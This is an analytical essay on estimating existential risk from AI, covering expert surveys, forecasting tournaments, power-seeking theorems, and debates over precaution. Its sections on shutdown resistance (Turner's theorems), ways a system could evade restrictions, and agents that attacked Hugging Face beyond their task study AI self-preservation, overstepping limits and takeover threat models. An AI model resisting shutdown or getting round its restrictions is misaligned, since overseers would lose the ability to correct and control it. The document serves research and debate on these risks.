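A probability of doom also doesn't show what a person expects to happen. Suppose two people both say 10 per cent. The first is certain that developers will build dangerous systems, but thinks society has a 90 per cent chance of controlling them. The second thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that developers will build dangerous systems, but is certain that such systems would be fatal. A programme to improve society's response would greatly reduce the first person's estimate and leave the second person's unchanged.

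Conditional questions reveal such differences. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times afterwards, so they disagreed mostly about what AGI would do and only slightly about whether it would arrive by 2070.

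In its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4 per cent if developers also protected their models against misuse and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their orders and customers.

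On these figures, the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase. This forecast is far more useful to a minister than "10 per cent", because it connects a measurable capability and two possible policies to a defined harm. It also allows an early check. Most of the experts had expected AI to reach that level on the test only after 2030, but FRI and the organisation SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it in the spring of 2025.

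The answers still depend on people's judgement, and a conditional probability isn't automatically a causal one, as the smoke alarm example showed. An expert who imagines a world where AI passes the test may also imagine cheaper laboratory equipment and more people trying to make weapons, and so attribute the risk from those changes to AI. The condition also concerns a test score rather than laboratory work, and in the trial by Hong and colleagues AI gave novices no clear gain on the core laboratory tasks. Anyone who assumed that success on the test would mean success in the laboratory has reason to lower the 1.5 per cent estimate, though skilled attackers might benefit more than the undergraduates in the trial did.

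### What the latest surveys found

Large surveys reach many more people but give each much less time to think. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. In the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent.

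The median doubled while the mean rose by only about an eighth, possibly because many people answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 per cent. The mean is higher than the median in both rounds because a minority gave very high estimates. In the latest round, 26 per cent of respondents put the risk at 25 per cent or more.

The organisers wrote to almost 20,000 addresses, and about 10 per cent of the recipients replied. The organisers think that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less in the journals and conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list. The wording of the questions also had a large effect. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation,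 they gave a 50 per cent chance by 2098.

The answers depend at least as much on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly modified version of the extinction question to people at a Harvard event on the subject. Their median answer was about 50 per cent before anyone had spoken. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least concerned. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether reading about the arguments made people worried or whether they read more because they were already worried.

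When researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, only about 3 per cent named existential risk (Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up about three times as often. These answers are compatible with the AI Impacts survey, since a person can think extinction 10 per cent likely and still worry more about harms that are already happening. But they make the 10 per cent figure look less like a settled conviction. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

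The largest recent Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covered nearer and smaller harms. In three rounds of questions in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. The highest estimate was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Assuming practical countermeasures, the experts still put five risks above 10 per cent and none below 5 per cent.

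"Catastrophic" has a much lower threshold here than in the tournament. It could mean a million deaths, but also a loss of 100 billion dollars, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost by the comparison Carlsmith used. The numbers are also hard to believe together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85, or 85 per cent

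The risks overlap a good deal, so the experts' answers imply less than this. For example, a biological weapon designed with AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues say that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The percentages are more useful for comparing the 24 risks.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower spread than among human experts. This agreement is less informative than it would be if the models had reached it independently, because they learned from much of the same text, presumably including articles about what experts think. Adding all 241 models to a panel might therefore add little more than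 one opinion.

### Are such numbers fit for policy?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways of justifying a probability. The first is to count similar past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but nothing in history is similar enough to human extinction by AI. The second is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, as physicists sometimes can, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is subjective judgement, which they regard as too weak a basis for restricting what people may do.

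Superforecasters have earned their reputation with correct predictions, but Karger says that most research on forecasting concerns events with a true probability between 20 and 80 per cent, and that nobody yet knows how to elicit very small probabilities. Skill at small probabilities is also hard to detect. If a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters when the true chance is 0.1 per cent, most likely none will happen, and the forecaster will look excellent despite being wrong by a factor of ten. Exposing the mistake reliably would take thousands of such questions.

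The form of the question can also affect the answers. When FRI asked members of the public about extinction in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, and among experts, most of whom already had a view. That is plausible, but even a tenfold effect would exceed the gap between the tournament's two groups.

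One reply is that policymakers can't avoid estimates. Karger argues that a legislature is already assuming something about whether the dangers of AI are big enough to matter when it debates or ignores them. A published forecast at least lets people say why they think it is too high or too low. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by the economist Matt Clancy, weighs the benefits of science against its dangers using the tournament's forecasts as the best available estimates of future biological catastrophes, though it adds that they aren't necessarily correct. These are reasons to write down an estimate, but they don't show that the estimate is accurate, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

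A better reply is that some decisions don't depend on which estimate is right. FRI asked the tournament's participants how they would divide an extra 10,000 dollars, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. Both the superforecasters and the experts gave the largest share to AI, even though their estimates of the extinction risk differed eightfold. At the end of the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they had to divide 50 billion dollars in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks. But deciding where to spend a little more money on research is easier than deciding whether to forbid a technology, and for the second decision the difference between 0.38 and 3 per cent could matter a great deal.

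Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism also applies less strongly to conditional questions about harms that have precedents. The experts in the biological study could reason from past epidemics, laboratory accidents and failed attacks. Further trials like that of Hong and colleagues can test some of their assumptions, but nobody can test the bare 10 per cent in this way.

Karger accepts part of the criticism. He cites research on why American intelligence agencies made little use of crowd forecasts that had proved accurate. Analysts had little to gain from taking part, and decision-makers wanted to know the mechanism behind a prediction before they acted on it. He thinks the decision-makers' reluctance to "take a number and run" might be good.

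## Why superior intelligence is hard to model

A decision-maker who asks for the mechanism behind a forecast about superintelligence will not get a complete one. Cowen treated the lack of a model as a shortcoming of the people making the claims. Another explanation is that superintelligence is itself hard to model, and may remain so until the danger has arrived.

### Three persuasion paradoxes

Nielsen describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that stand in the way of any strong argument about extinction by AI.

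The most direct way to convince a doubter is to describe a route to extinction in detail, but a detailed enough description also gives instructions for causing it. Publishing working directions for a cheap antimatter bomb, for example, would prove the danger by creating it. Nielsen once heard an AI investor complain that people who predict doom never describe convincingly how it will happen. He understands the frustration but thinks the vagueness is worth preserving.

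Nuclear weapons posed the same problem, and the American government dealt with much of it by publishing the effects of a bomb while keeping the design secret. Its 1950 handbook described the blast, heat and radiation of atomic weapons in enough detail for readers to work out what a bomb would do to a city. Scientists with clearance checked the secret parts, and the 1946 calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere stayed secret until the 1970s.

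Researchers can divide a threat model for AI in a similar way, openly describing how training might produce a system that seeks power but leaving out the weapon it would use. The paradox therefore justifies missing detail about some steps but not others. However, if researchers keep a model secret, outsiders can't tell whether it exists.

A convincing warning can also change what people do, and so prevent the harm it predicts. Suppose that a danger has a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster if people ignore it and a 2 per cent chance if they act. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they will act, the overall risk is 18.2 per cent. A persuasive warning that raises this chance to 90 per cent reduces the overall risk to 3.8 per cent. If no disaster follows, the warning will look like a false alarm.

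The warnings about CFCs had this effect, since they led to the Montreal Protocol. But the chemists' model remained valid after the treaty, because it described what would happen to the ozone layer both if people kept releasing CFCs and if they stopped. The treaty changed which prediction applied but not the predictions themselves, just as the two conditional risks in the example stay at 20 and 2 per cent throughout. Climate scientists likewise publish separate projections for different levels of emissions.

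So this paradox undermines a single forecast much more than a causal model. Nielsen calls "probability of doom" a misleading concept, because the outcome depends on choices, and he has often heard people at AI companies use the phrase fatalistically. A causal model may still be hard to check, because a sudden takeover by AI might cause no partial damage to measure. Ozone, by contrast, thinned gradually, which let scientists check the first prediction before the treaty took effect.

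Nielsen's remaining paradox is that if people can describe a pathway in detail, it doesn't require a superhuman mind to think of it. Novelists have the same trouble writing characters cleverer than themselves. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called this barrier "an opaque wall across the future". Nielsen adds that the wall isn't completely opaque, since a superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics and logic.

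Cryptographers base their work on limits of this kind, rather than on guesses about what an attacker will think of, because they must protect messages from people who may be cleverer than they are. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need about 10 billion billion years to try them all, however intelligent its builder was. For some systems, cryptographers can also prove that finding any shortcut would mean solving a mathematical problem that experts have failed to solve for decades.

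But the guarantee covers only the cipher. An attacker can steal the key or bribe someone who has it, and nobody has a comparable calculation for what a superintelligence could persuade people to do. Where such limits are missing, a pathway that humans could follow is still useful as a minimum estimate of the threat, because a more capable system could follow it too. Nielsen suggests that if a malevolent AI could use some capability to take over the world, a person with an obedient AI could probably use the same capability to do great damage. He would like people to pay more attention to that kind of misuse.

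As he acknowledges, all three obstacles exist whether the fear of AI is well founded or "total baloney". The lack of any detailed scenario is normally a fair reason to doubt a danger, but it is a weaker reason here because people who knew of a scenario might keep quiet. However, somebody with a groundless fear could offer the same excuse.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

When asked for a detailed pathway, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others often use an analogy from chess. An amateur playing the world champion can predict that the champion will win but not which moves the champion will make, because anyone who could predict the moves would play equally well.

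In chess, this inference rests on an enormous record. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player whose rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Under the Elo formula, a lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Anyone can check these figures against the results of millions of games. The formula doesn't include any moves, so the analogy does show that a good forecast doesn't always require a causal pathway.

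However, the record comes from contests in which the players start with equal pieces, want opposite results, and have ratings from the same game as the forecast. If the best chess program starts without its queen, a grandmaster with time to think will usually beat it. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, so extra intelligence doesn't help either of them. How much intelligence helps depends on the game and the starting position, and an AI system that turned against people would probably start with far fewer resources than they have. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that the rules of chess are a good model of chess but not of a war between two medieval kingdoms.

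To support the same inference for AI, researchers would need results from many open-ended contests. They could set systems of different ability against human defenders in sealed networks, simulated markets and negotiations, give the humans various head starts, and record who wins. If the results followed a curve like Elo's, and ratings from one kind of contest predicted the winners of another, researchers could cautiously extend the curve to systems that don't exist yet. If ratings didn't carry over, the chess reply would be much weaker. The attack on Hugging Face would be one mixed result in such a record, since the agents got past several barriers but lost their access within days.

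Even a perfectly accurate rating would not measure motive. Two chess players are trying to beat each other, but comparing an AI system to a chess opponent takes for granted that it is trying to beat us.

### What an informative model would have to contain

Kovarik and colleagues use the name Extinction-level Goodhart's Law for the claim that almost any goal leads to human extinction if a powerful system pursues it to the extreme. The name refers to the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They ask what a formal model would need in order to test a weak version of the claim, which concerns only what happens as optimisation increases without limit. They take no position on whether this version is true.

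An example about a rocket illustrates their method. Alice points her rocket at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob objects that the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. A model for testing Bob's argument can be crude, but it must include the Moon's motion. Without that, it can't test the argument, however accurately it represents the engine.

The argument about AI has four steps. First, people will specify their values imperfectly. Second, a system with an imperfect goal will have reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource. Third, extreme disruption will kill people, because they depend on their bodies and their environment. Fourth, restrictions on the system will fail if it is powerful enough. Kovarik and colleagues derive one condition from each step and add a general one about accuracy.

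| What the model must have | An example without it |
|---|---|
| Makers who tried to represent the real situation fairly accurately | Chess as a model of a medieval war |
| Concepts such as "human" and "harm" that are not basic building blocks | A game with two actions, labelled "help" and "harm" |
| Surroundings that the system can alter or dismantle almost completely | A virtual conference venue made of inert objects |
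| An outcome that represents human extinction | A racing game in which a boat can crash |
| At least one way for the system to get round restrictions | A model of Earth built in the game Minecraft |

For the last condition, they imagine a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, build a helper outside the circle, erase the chalk, or do something its designers never foresaw. A model has to allow at least one of these.

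To prove general results about a model, experts would also have to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and show that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for simple decision problems and some forms of poker, but not for a simulation of the whole world. Each of the five conditions makes a model more complicated, and none of the imaginary worlds that Kovarik and colleagues use to illustrate them can be solved this way. Experiments could replace proofs, but an experiment on extremely powerful AI would require building it first. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction by AI might be invisible to current scientific methods.

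They conclude only that a model that meets all the conditions will probably be very hard to analyse, and they allow that researchers might split the problem into parts with manageable models. Their standard of proof is also much stricter than anything Cowen asked for. Climate scientists run simulations and compare the results with measurements, rather than deriving optimal strategies for anyone. The weak version of the law also doesn't specify how much optimisation it takes to become dangerous, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

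### Counting the preferences that favour staying on

Researchers can still use formal models to answer narrower questions, such as whether a system with an unknown goal would let people switch it off. The answer is relevant to the motive that the chess analogy assumes.

Suppose a system chooses once between staying on and shutting down. If it stays on, it can bring about any one of three outcomes, A, B or C. If it shuts down, the only possible outcome is D. Nobody knows what the system wants, so we draw a value for each outcome at random from the same range, and the system picks the outcome with the highest value. Each of the four is equally likely to come top, so the chance that the system prefers to stay on is:

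3 / (3 + 1) = 75 per cent

If 99 outcomes require the system to stay on and the only other outcome is shutdown, the chance that it prefers to stay on would be 99 per cent. It doesn't need to fear death to stay on, because its preferred outcome is probably among the 99.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved general results of this kind. They define a position's power as roughly the average value an agent could obtain from it across many possible goals. If values range evenly from 0 to 1, the best of three random values averages 0.75, while a single value averages 0.5. A system that can reach three outcomes by staying on but only one by shutting down therefore has more power if it stays on.

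Their agents always follow the best plan, in a world with a finite number of states and a reward for each state. The theorems don't depend on drawing rewards at random. Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and consider every way of shuffling them among the states. In the example, four different values can be shuffled in 24 ways, and 18 of them favour staying on. The main results, slightly simplified, are:

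- If the options open from one state include a relabelled copy of the options open from another, at least as many shuffles give the first state more power as give it less.
- If two actions lead to separate regions, and one region contains a copy of the other's options, at least as many shuffles favour the action with more options as favour the other.
- If an agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, and has more than one state in which it could stay for ever, at least as many shuffles favour ending up somewhere other than any particular one of those states as favour staying there.

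Programmers usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so agents of the last kind tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, dodging the ghost is best under most shuffles of the rewards, because death leads to one final screen while survival leaves thousands of outcomes possible.

Real systems don't plan perfectly, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that a system can tend to seek power without perfect planning. Being "retargetable" is enough, meaning that a change in the system's settings can redirect it from one outcome to others. If each setting that leads to shutdown can be matched with three settings of its own that keep the system on, then at least three times as many settings lead to staying on as to shutdown.

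Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge. One older learning method never found its way out of the first room, so no reward for collecting items could make it leave. A method that explores the whole level can learn to go wherever the rewards are. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable and will therefore produce systems more inclined to seek power.

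These results are rigorous because the models are simple. The models contain no people and no outcome that represents extinction, so they fail at least one of the conditions that Kovarik and colleagues set. Turner and colleagues prove that certain agents tend to keep their options open, but only conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at everybody else's expense.

An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares does include resources. As the philosopher Thorstad explains, it represents an AI system that moves resources between regions of the universe, one of which contains humanity. Suppose the system can lose at most 10 units of value from anything that happens in the human region, and can gain 12 units elsewhere by using that region's resources. Its best plan then involves taking them. This follows almost immediately from the assumptions, so the result depends on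 how much weight the system gives to the human region. Thorstad points out that its designers would presumably choose a high weight, and the same theorem would then imply that the system moves resources towards people.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that are often conflated. The first is that power would help with many goals, the second is that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and the third is that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. An argument that AI would take over needs the third claim, which doesn't follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

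Thorstad objects that the theorems concern only power in Turner's sense, which means being well placed to achieve one's goals. An agent could use such power to save whales, for example. He adds that a preference for keeping options open doesn't imply a wish to disempower people. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it could leave fewer agents to interact with.

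Another objection begins with a thought experiment in which the designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the system does things like counting sheep. The system can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. Suppose Dreamland offers nine outcomes in the earlier example, while staying out still offers three. Dreamland then has nine of the twelve outcomes, so three quarters of random preferences favour going there.

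If real systems would behave like this, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated system would instead treat the nine dreams as one because they are much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour, including whether it would resist an ordinary shutdown. This is a strong objection to counting states. A defender could count only outcomes that differ in ways relevant to the system's goals, but that requires knowing something about those goals, which the theorems were supposed to make unnecessary.

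Thorstad's deepest objection is that we learn little about actual preferences by shuffling them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who would rob her, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of shuffles in which he would prefer a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, if training made 99 out of 100 systems value shutdown most, only 1 per cent would prefer to stay on, even though 18 of the 24 shuffles favour staying on.

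Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that some shuffles may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. But they think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. So the theorems show roughly what to expect from a goal chosen blindly, while the dispute is about how well training can target a particular goal, which can't be settled by counting preferences.

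Thorstad is fairly optimistic about the aims AI systems will have. He grants that systems trained on simple games have learned the wrong goals, such as collecting keys instead of opening chests. But he thinks language models understand human morality too well to make such mistakes on a catastrophic scale. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

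In his earlier paper on the theorems, Thorstad made a related objection to the idea of agents wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand why they shouldn't. But a system can know human values without sharing them, like Carlsmith's chess program. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were exceeding their task. So a good answer in conversation is weak evidence of how a system will behave when pursuing a goal.

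Experiments would provide better evidence. Researchers could train many systems in different ways, give them tasks that a shutdown would interrupt, and record how often they resist. The results would replace the assumed 75 per cent with a measured frequency and show which kinds of training change it. They would apply most directly to systems that people can still safely switch off, and researchers would need a separate argument that more capable systems would behave the same way.

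## Whether a risk without a full model should count

Experiments on shutdown may take years, and companies are building more capable systems in the meantime. People therefore have to decide what to believe and do about a danger they can only partly specify. Cowen gave his answer in March 2023, shortly before he asked for a model.

### Cowen's case for agnosticism

Cowen (2023) argues in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would bring. The press made possible the scientific and industrial revolutions and perhaps the wars of religion, and it later spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. People knew just as little about the future at the start of the fossil fuel era. Cowen therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario, including human extinction, as a distant possibility.

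He also thinks that reasoning about the far future makes people too pessimistic. Describing a thriving city in 2150 requires explaining how its people earn a living, govern themselves and get on with their machines, while a story in which everyone dies requires only one disaster. So the longer people argue about the future, the more likely destruction seems to them, regardless of how likely it really is.

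Cowen's warning is fair, but it starts from the fact that destroying is easier than creating, which is true of real cities as well as of stories about them. A fire can destroy in one night what took a century to build. Some of the pessimism may therefore reflect how the world works.

The printing press is also an imperfect comparison. Its long-run effects depended on what millions of people chose to print over centuries. Engineers can answer a much narrower question, such as whether a particular reactor design could melt down, without knowing how nuclear power will change history. The claim that training may produce a system that resists its developers is similar to the question about the reactor, but the later steps towards extinction are more like the long-run effects of the printing press.

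Cowen also argues that staying put isn't an option. For most of his readers' lives, the United States has been dominant and no technology has changed life radically, and he expects both conditions to end whatever anyone decides about AI. Going ahead with AI, in his view, at least offers immense benefits, including help against other existential risks, and keeps the United States ahead of China. He still supports alignment research and has funded some of it.

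### From uncertainty to safety

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three versions, using the example of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

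Perhaps Cowen means that things like this have hardly ever killed off humanity. But nobody has a record of earlier starships, and people can choose whichever record supports their view of AI. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, which suggests a risk near zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent.

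Perhaps Cowen means that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures, so its chance is 1 per cent. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, or they might be long dead. But that figure depends on how finely someone divides the possible futures. If there are ten, extinction has a 10 per cent chance, and splitting one harmless future into 91 versions reduces this to 1 per cent without making anyone safer. Dividing the futures can also hide a danger. If 100 separate routes to extinction each have a 0.1 per cent chance, every specific scenario is unlikely, as Cowen says, but the total is close to 10 per cent.

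Or perhaps he means that nobody should believe in a danger without proof. Alexander recalls doctors who told people to relax about the new coronavirus because no study had shown that it spread between humans, though no study had ruled that out either.

Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI at 33 per cent, and asks what probability Cowen means by "distant possibility". He says anyone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. This rule fails for the same reason as the list of futures. A totally uncertain person would have to give 50 per cent each to extinction before 2050, extinction between 2050 and 2100, and extinction at any time before 2100, but the first two probabilities must add up to the third. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't support a high probability any more than a low one.

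The better part of Cowen's essay is the claim that standing still is impossible, which none of Alexander's three versions includes. If stopping and continuing both have unknown results, uncertainty is not a reason to choose either. Cowen argues for continuing by predicting that AI will bring great benefits and may prolong American leadership, but he also says nobody is good at predicting the effects of a radical technology.

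### A lower bar for bigger dangers

Safety engineers routinely have to act under uncertainty. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, states their rule as "the more disastrous a potential failure, the more improbable it needs to be" before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow the same rule when they treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients to avoid missing a real one. Price infers that someone who wants to set a possible catastrophe aside needs a much stronger case than someone who wants to examine it.

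Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied seals for the booster rockets, had argued that the cold made a launch too dangerous. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought one in 100 was more realistic. For AI, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the species of roughly one in 10 million, which is the rate of serious accidents per flight in commercial aviation.

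The aviation figure is hard to apply because it is a risk per flight, and it isn't clear whether the AI equivalent of a flight is a model, a year or the whole technology. Other safety limits also become unworkable at this scale. Under the old Dutch rule for chemical plants, an accident that killed 8 billion people would be allowed at most once in about 60 billion trillion years, and nobody could show that any activity meets such a limit.

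If the standard for counting a risk keeps falling as the potential damage grows, any sufficiently terrible story seems to meet it. For example, a stranger could tell you that a demon will destroy a million inhabited planets unless you paint your door blue. However unlikely you think this is, the stranger could keep adding planets until the threat met the standard.

Price has a partial answer, because he also advises decision-makers to listen to experts, as far as they can tell who the experts are. That advice rules out the demon, but it doesn't settle the matter for AI, since leading researchers are on both sides. Price acknowledges that the experts were easier to identify in the Challenger case, where the people who gave the warning had designed the part that failed.

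Asking for a mechanism is a better filter. Nothing connects the door with the planets, so it's just as easy to imagine a demon who hates blue doors, and the two stories cancel out. With mirror bacteria, biologists can explain why releasing one would be more dangerous than not releasing one, and there is no equally good argument that it would be safer. So an ordered list of steps can justify attention long before anyone can attach numbers to it, provided outsiders can check some of the steps. The argument that AI could take over partly passes this test, because researchers have observed specification gaming and unauthorised attacks, but not a sustained attempt to gain power.

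Taking a risk seriously may also require very little effort. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an overview of the field, concludes that discussing the dangers of superintelligence is justified even for people who think it very unlikely ever to arrive. Banning a technology imposes a much greater burden than discussing it, so the standard a risk must meet should depend on the burden of the response as well as the size of the danger.

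### What a precaution is worth

A simple rule from cost-benefit analysis combines these considerations. A precaution is worth its cost if:

probability × loss × share of the risk removed > cost

If a catastrophe killed all 8 billion people and each life were valued at $1 million, the loss would be $8,000 trillion. The table compares two hypothetical precautions. A programme of tests and audits costs $100 billion and removes 1 per cent of the risk, while a long halt to the development of the most advanced systems costs $20 trillion and removes 25 per cent. For simplicity, the table treats all the estimates as probabilities of extinction, although some also cover other permanent disasters.

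| Probability | Value of the tests | Worth $100 billion? | Value of the halt | Worth $20 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (Alexander) | $26 trillion | Yes | $660 trillion | Yes |
| 5% (Carlsmith in 2021) | $4 trillion | Yes | $100 trillion | Yes |
| 0.38% (superforecasters in the 2022 tournament) | $304 billion | Yes | $7.6 trillion | No |
| 0.12% (sceptics in the 2023 study) | $96 billion | No, narrowly | $2.4 trillion | No |
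| 1 in 10 million (Price's limit) | $8 million | No | $200 million | No |

The tests are justified if the probability is above 0.125 per cent, and the halt if it is above 1 per cent. Alexander's estimate is almost 90 times the superforecasters', yet both are high enough to justify the tests. A person can therefore oppose a halt and still think the danger is real.

The rule also shows why the lack of a model is a poor reason to do nothing. Suppose a minister is 99 per cent sure that the worried experts are completely wrong, but sees a 1 per cent chance that their estimate of 20 per cent is right. The minister's own estimate of the risk is then 0.2 per cent, which is enough to justify the tests. The minister would have to be about 99.4 per cent sure that the experts are wrong before the danger became too unlikely to justify them, and it is hard to be that sure about something nobody can model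 well.

However, the amount of risk that a precaution removes may be even more uncertain than the probability of harm. If the tests can't detect a deceptive system, they may remove almost none of the risk. If one country halts its research and less careful developers elsewhere take the lead, the halt increases the risk, and it does more harm the more dangerous AI is. Estimating a precaution's effect requires a causal model, so Cowen's demand for one is a stronger objection to a particular expensive policy than to concern about AI in general.

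The size of the loss depends on who is counted. If it includes people who might live in the future, and they outnumber people alive today by a thousand to one, the tests are worth their cost at a probability of about one in a million. The downside of a halt can be just as hard to estimate, since it should include the cures and other benefits that would be delayed. Cowen also complains that worried people are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state, and those effects are hard to quantify.

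The rule also treats each decision as final. A precaution may be valuable because it keeps later choices open, since a government can cancel a useless testing programme but nobody can reverse an extinction. Waiting can also be sensible if a cheap experiment will soon show whether an expensive precaution works. A precaution that passes the rule is better than doing nothing, but there might be a better use for the money. Anyone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the probabilities are too unreliable for policy will distrust the whole calculation.

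### One word, two kinds of intelligence

Some philosophers doubt the risk for a reason that has nothing to do with missing data. According to Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the standard argument has two premises:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goal. This is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formulated.

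Müller and Cannon think each premise is true of a different kind of intelligence. The first is true of general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. A generally intelligent system could ask whether its goals were worth pursuing, as people do, and might give up a bad one. A purely instrumental system wouldn't ask this, but it also wouldn't look beyond its task. For example, a chess program has no information about the rest of the world, including what the pieces look like.

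Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who fear superintelligence expect such a program to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. They don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this boundary arbitrary. If the program can think about banks and off switches, they see no reason why it couldn't also think about its goals.

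The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligence could consider whether to stop making paperclips and preserve ecosystems instead, but it would still judge both goals by the number of paperclips they would produce. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it wouldn't switch.

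He describes one exception, in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser obeys because that produces the most paperclips.

This answers the charge of arbitrariness for a system with one fixed final goal, but it's less clear what follows for systems without one. Häggström suggests that people change their goals partly because they don't know what their final goals are, or whether they have any. A neural network that learned a jumble of habits in training might be in the same position.

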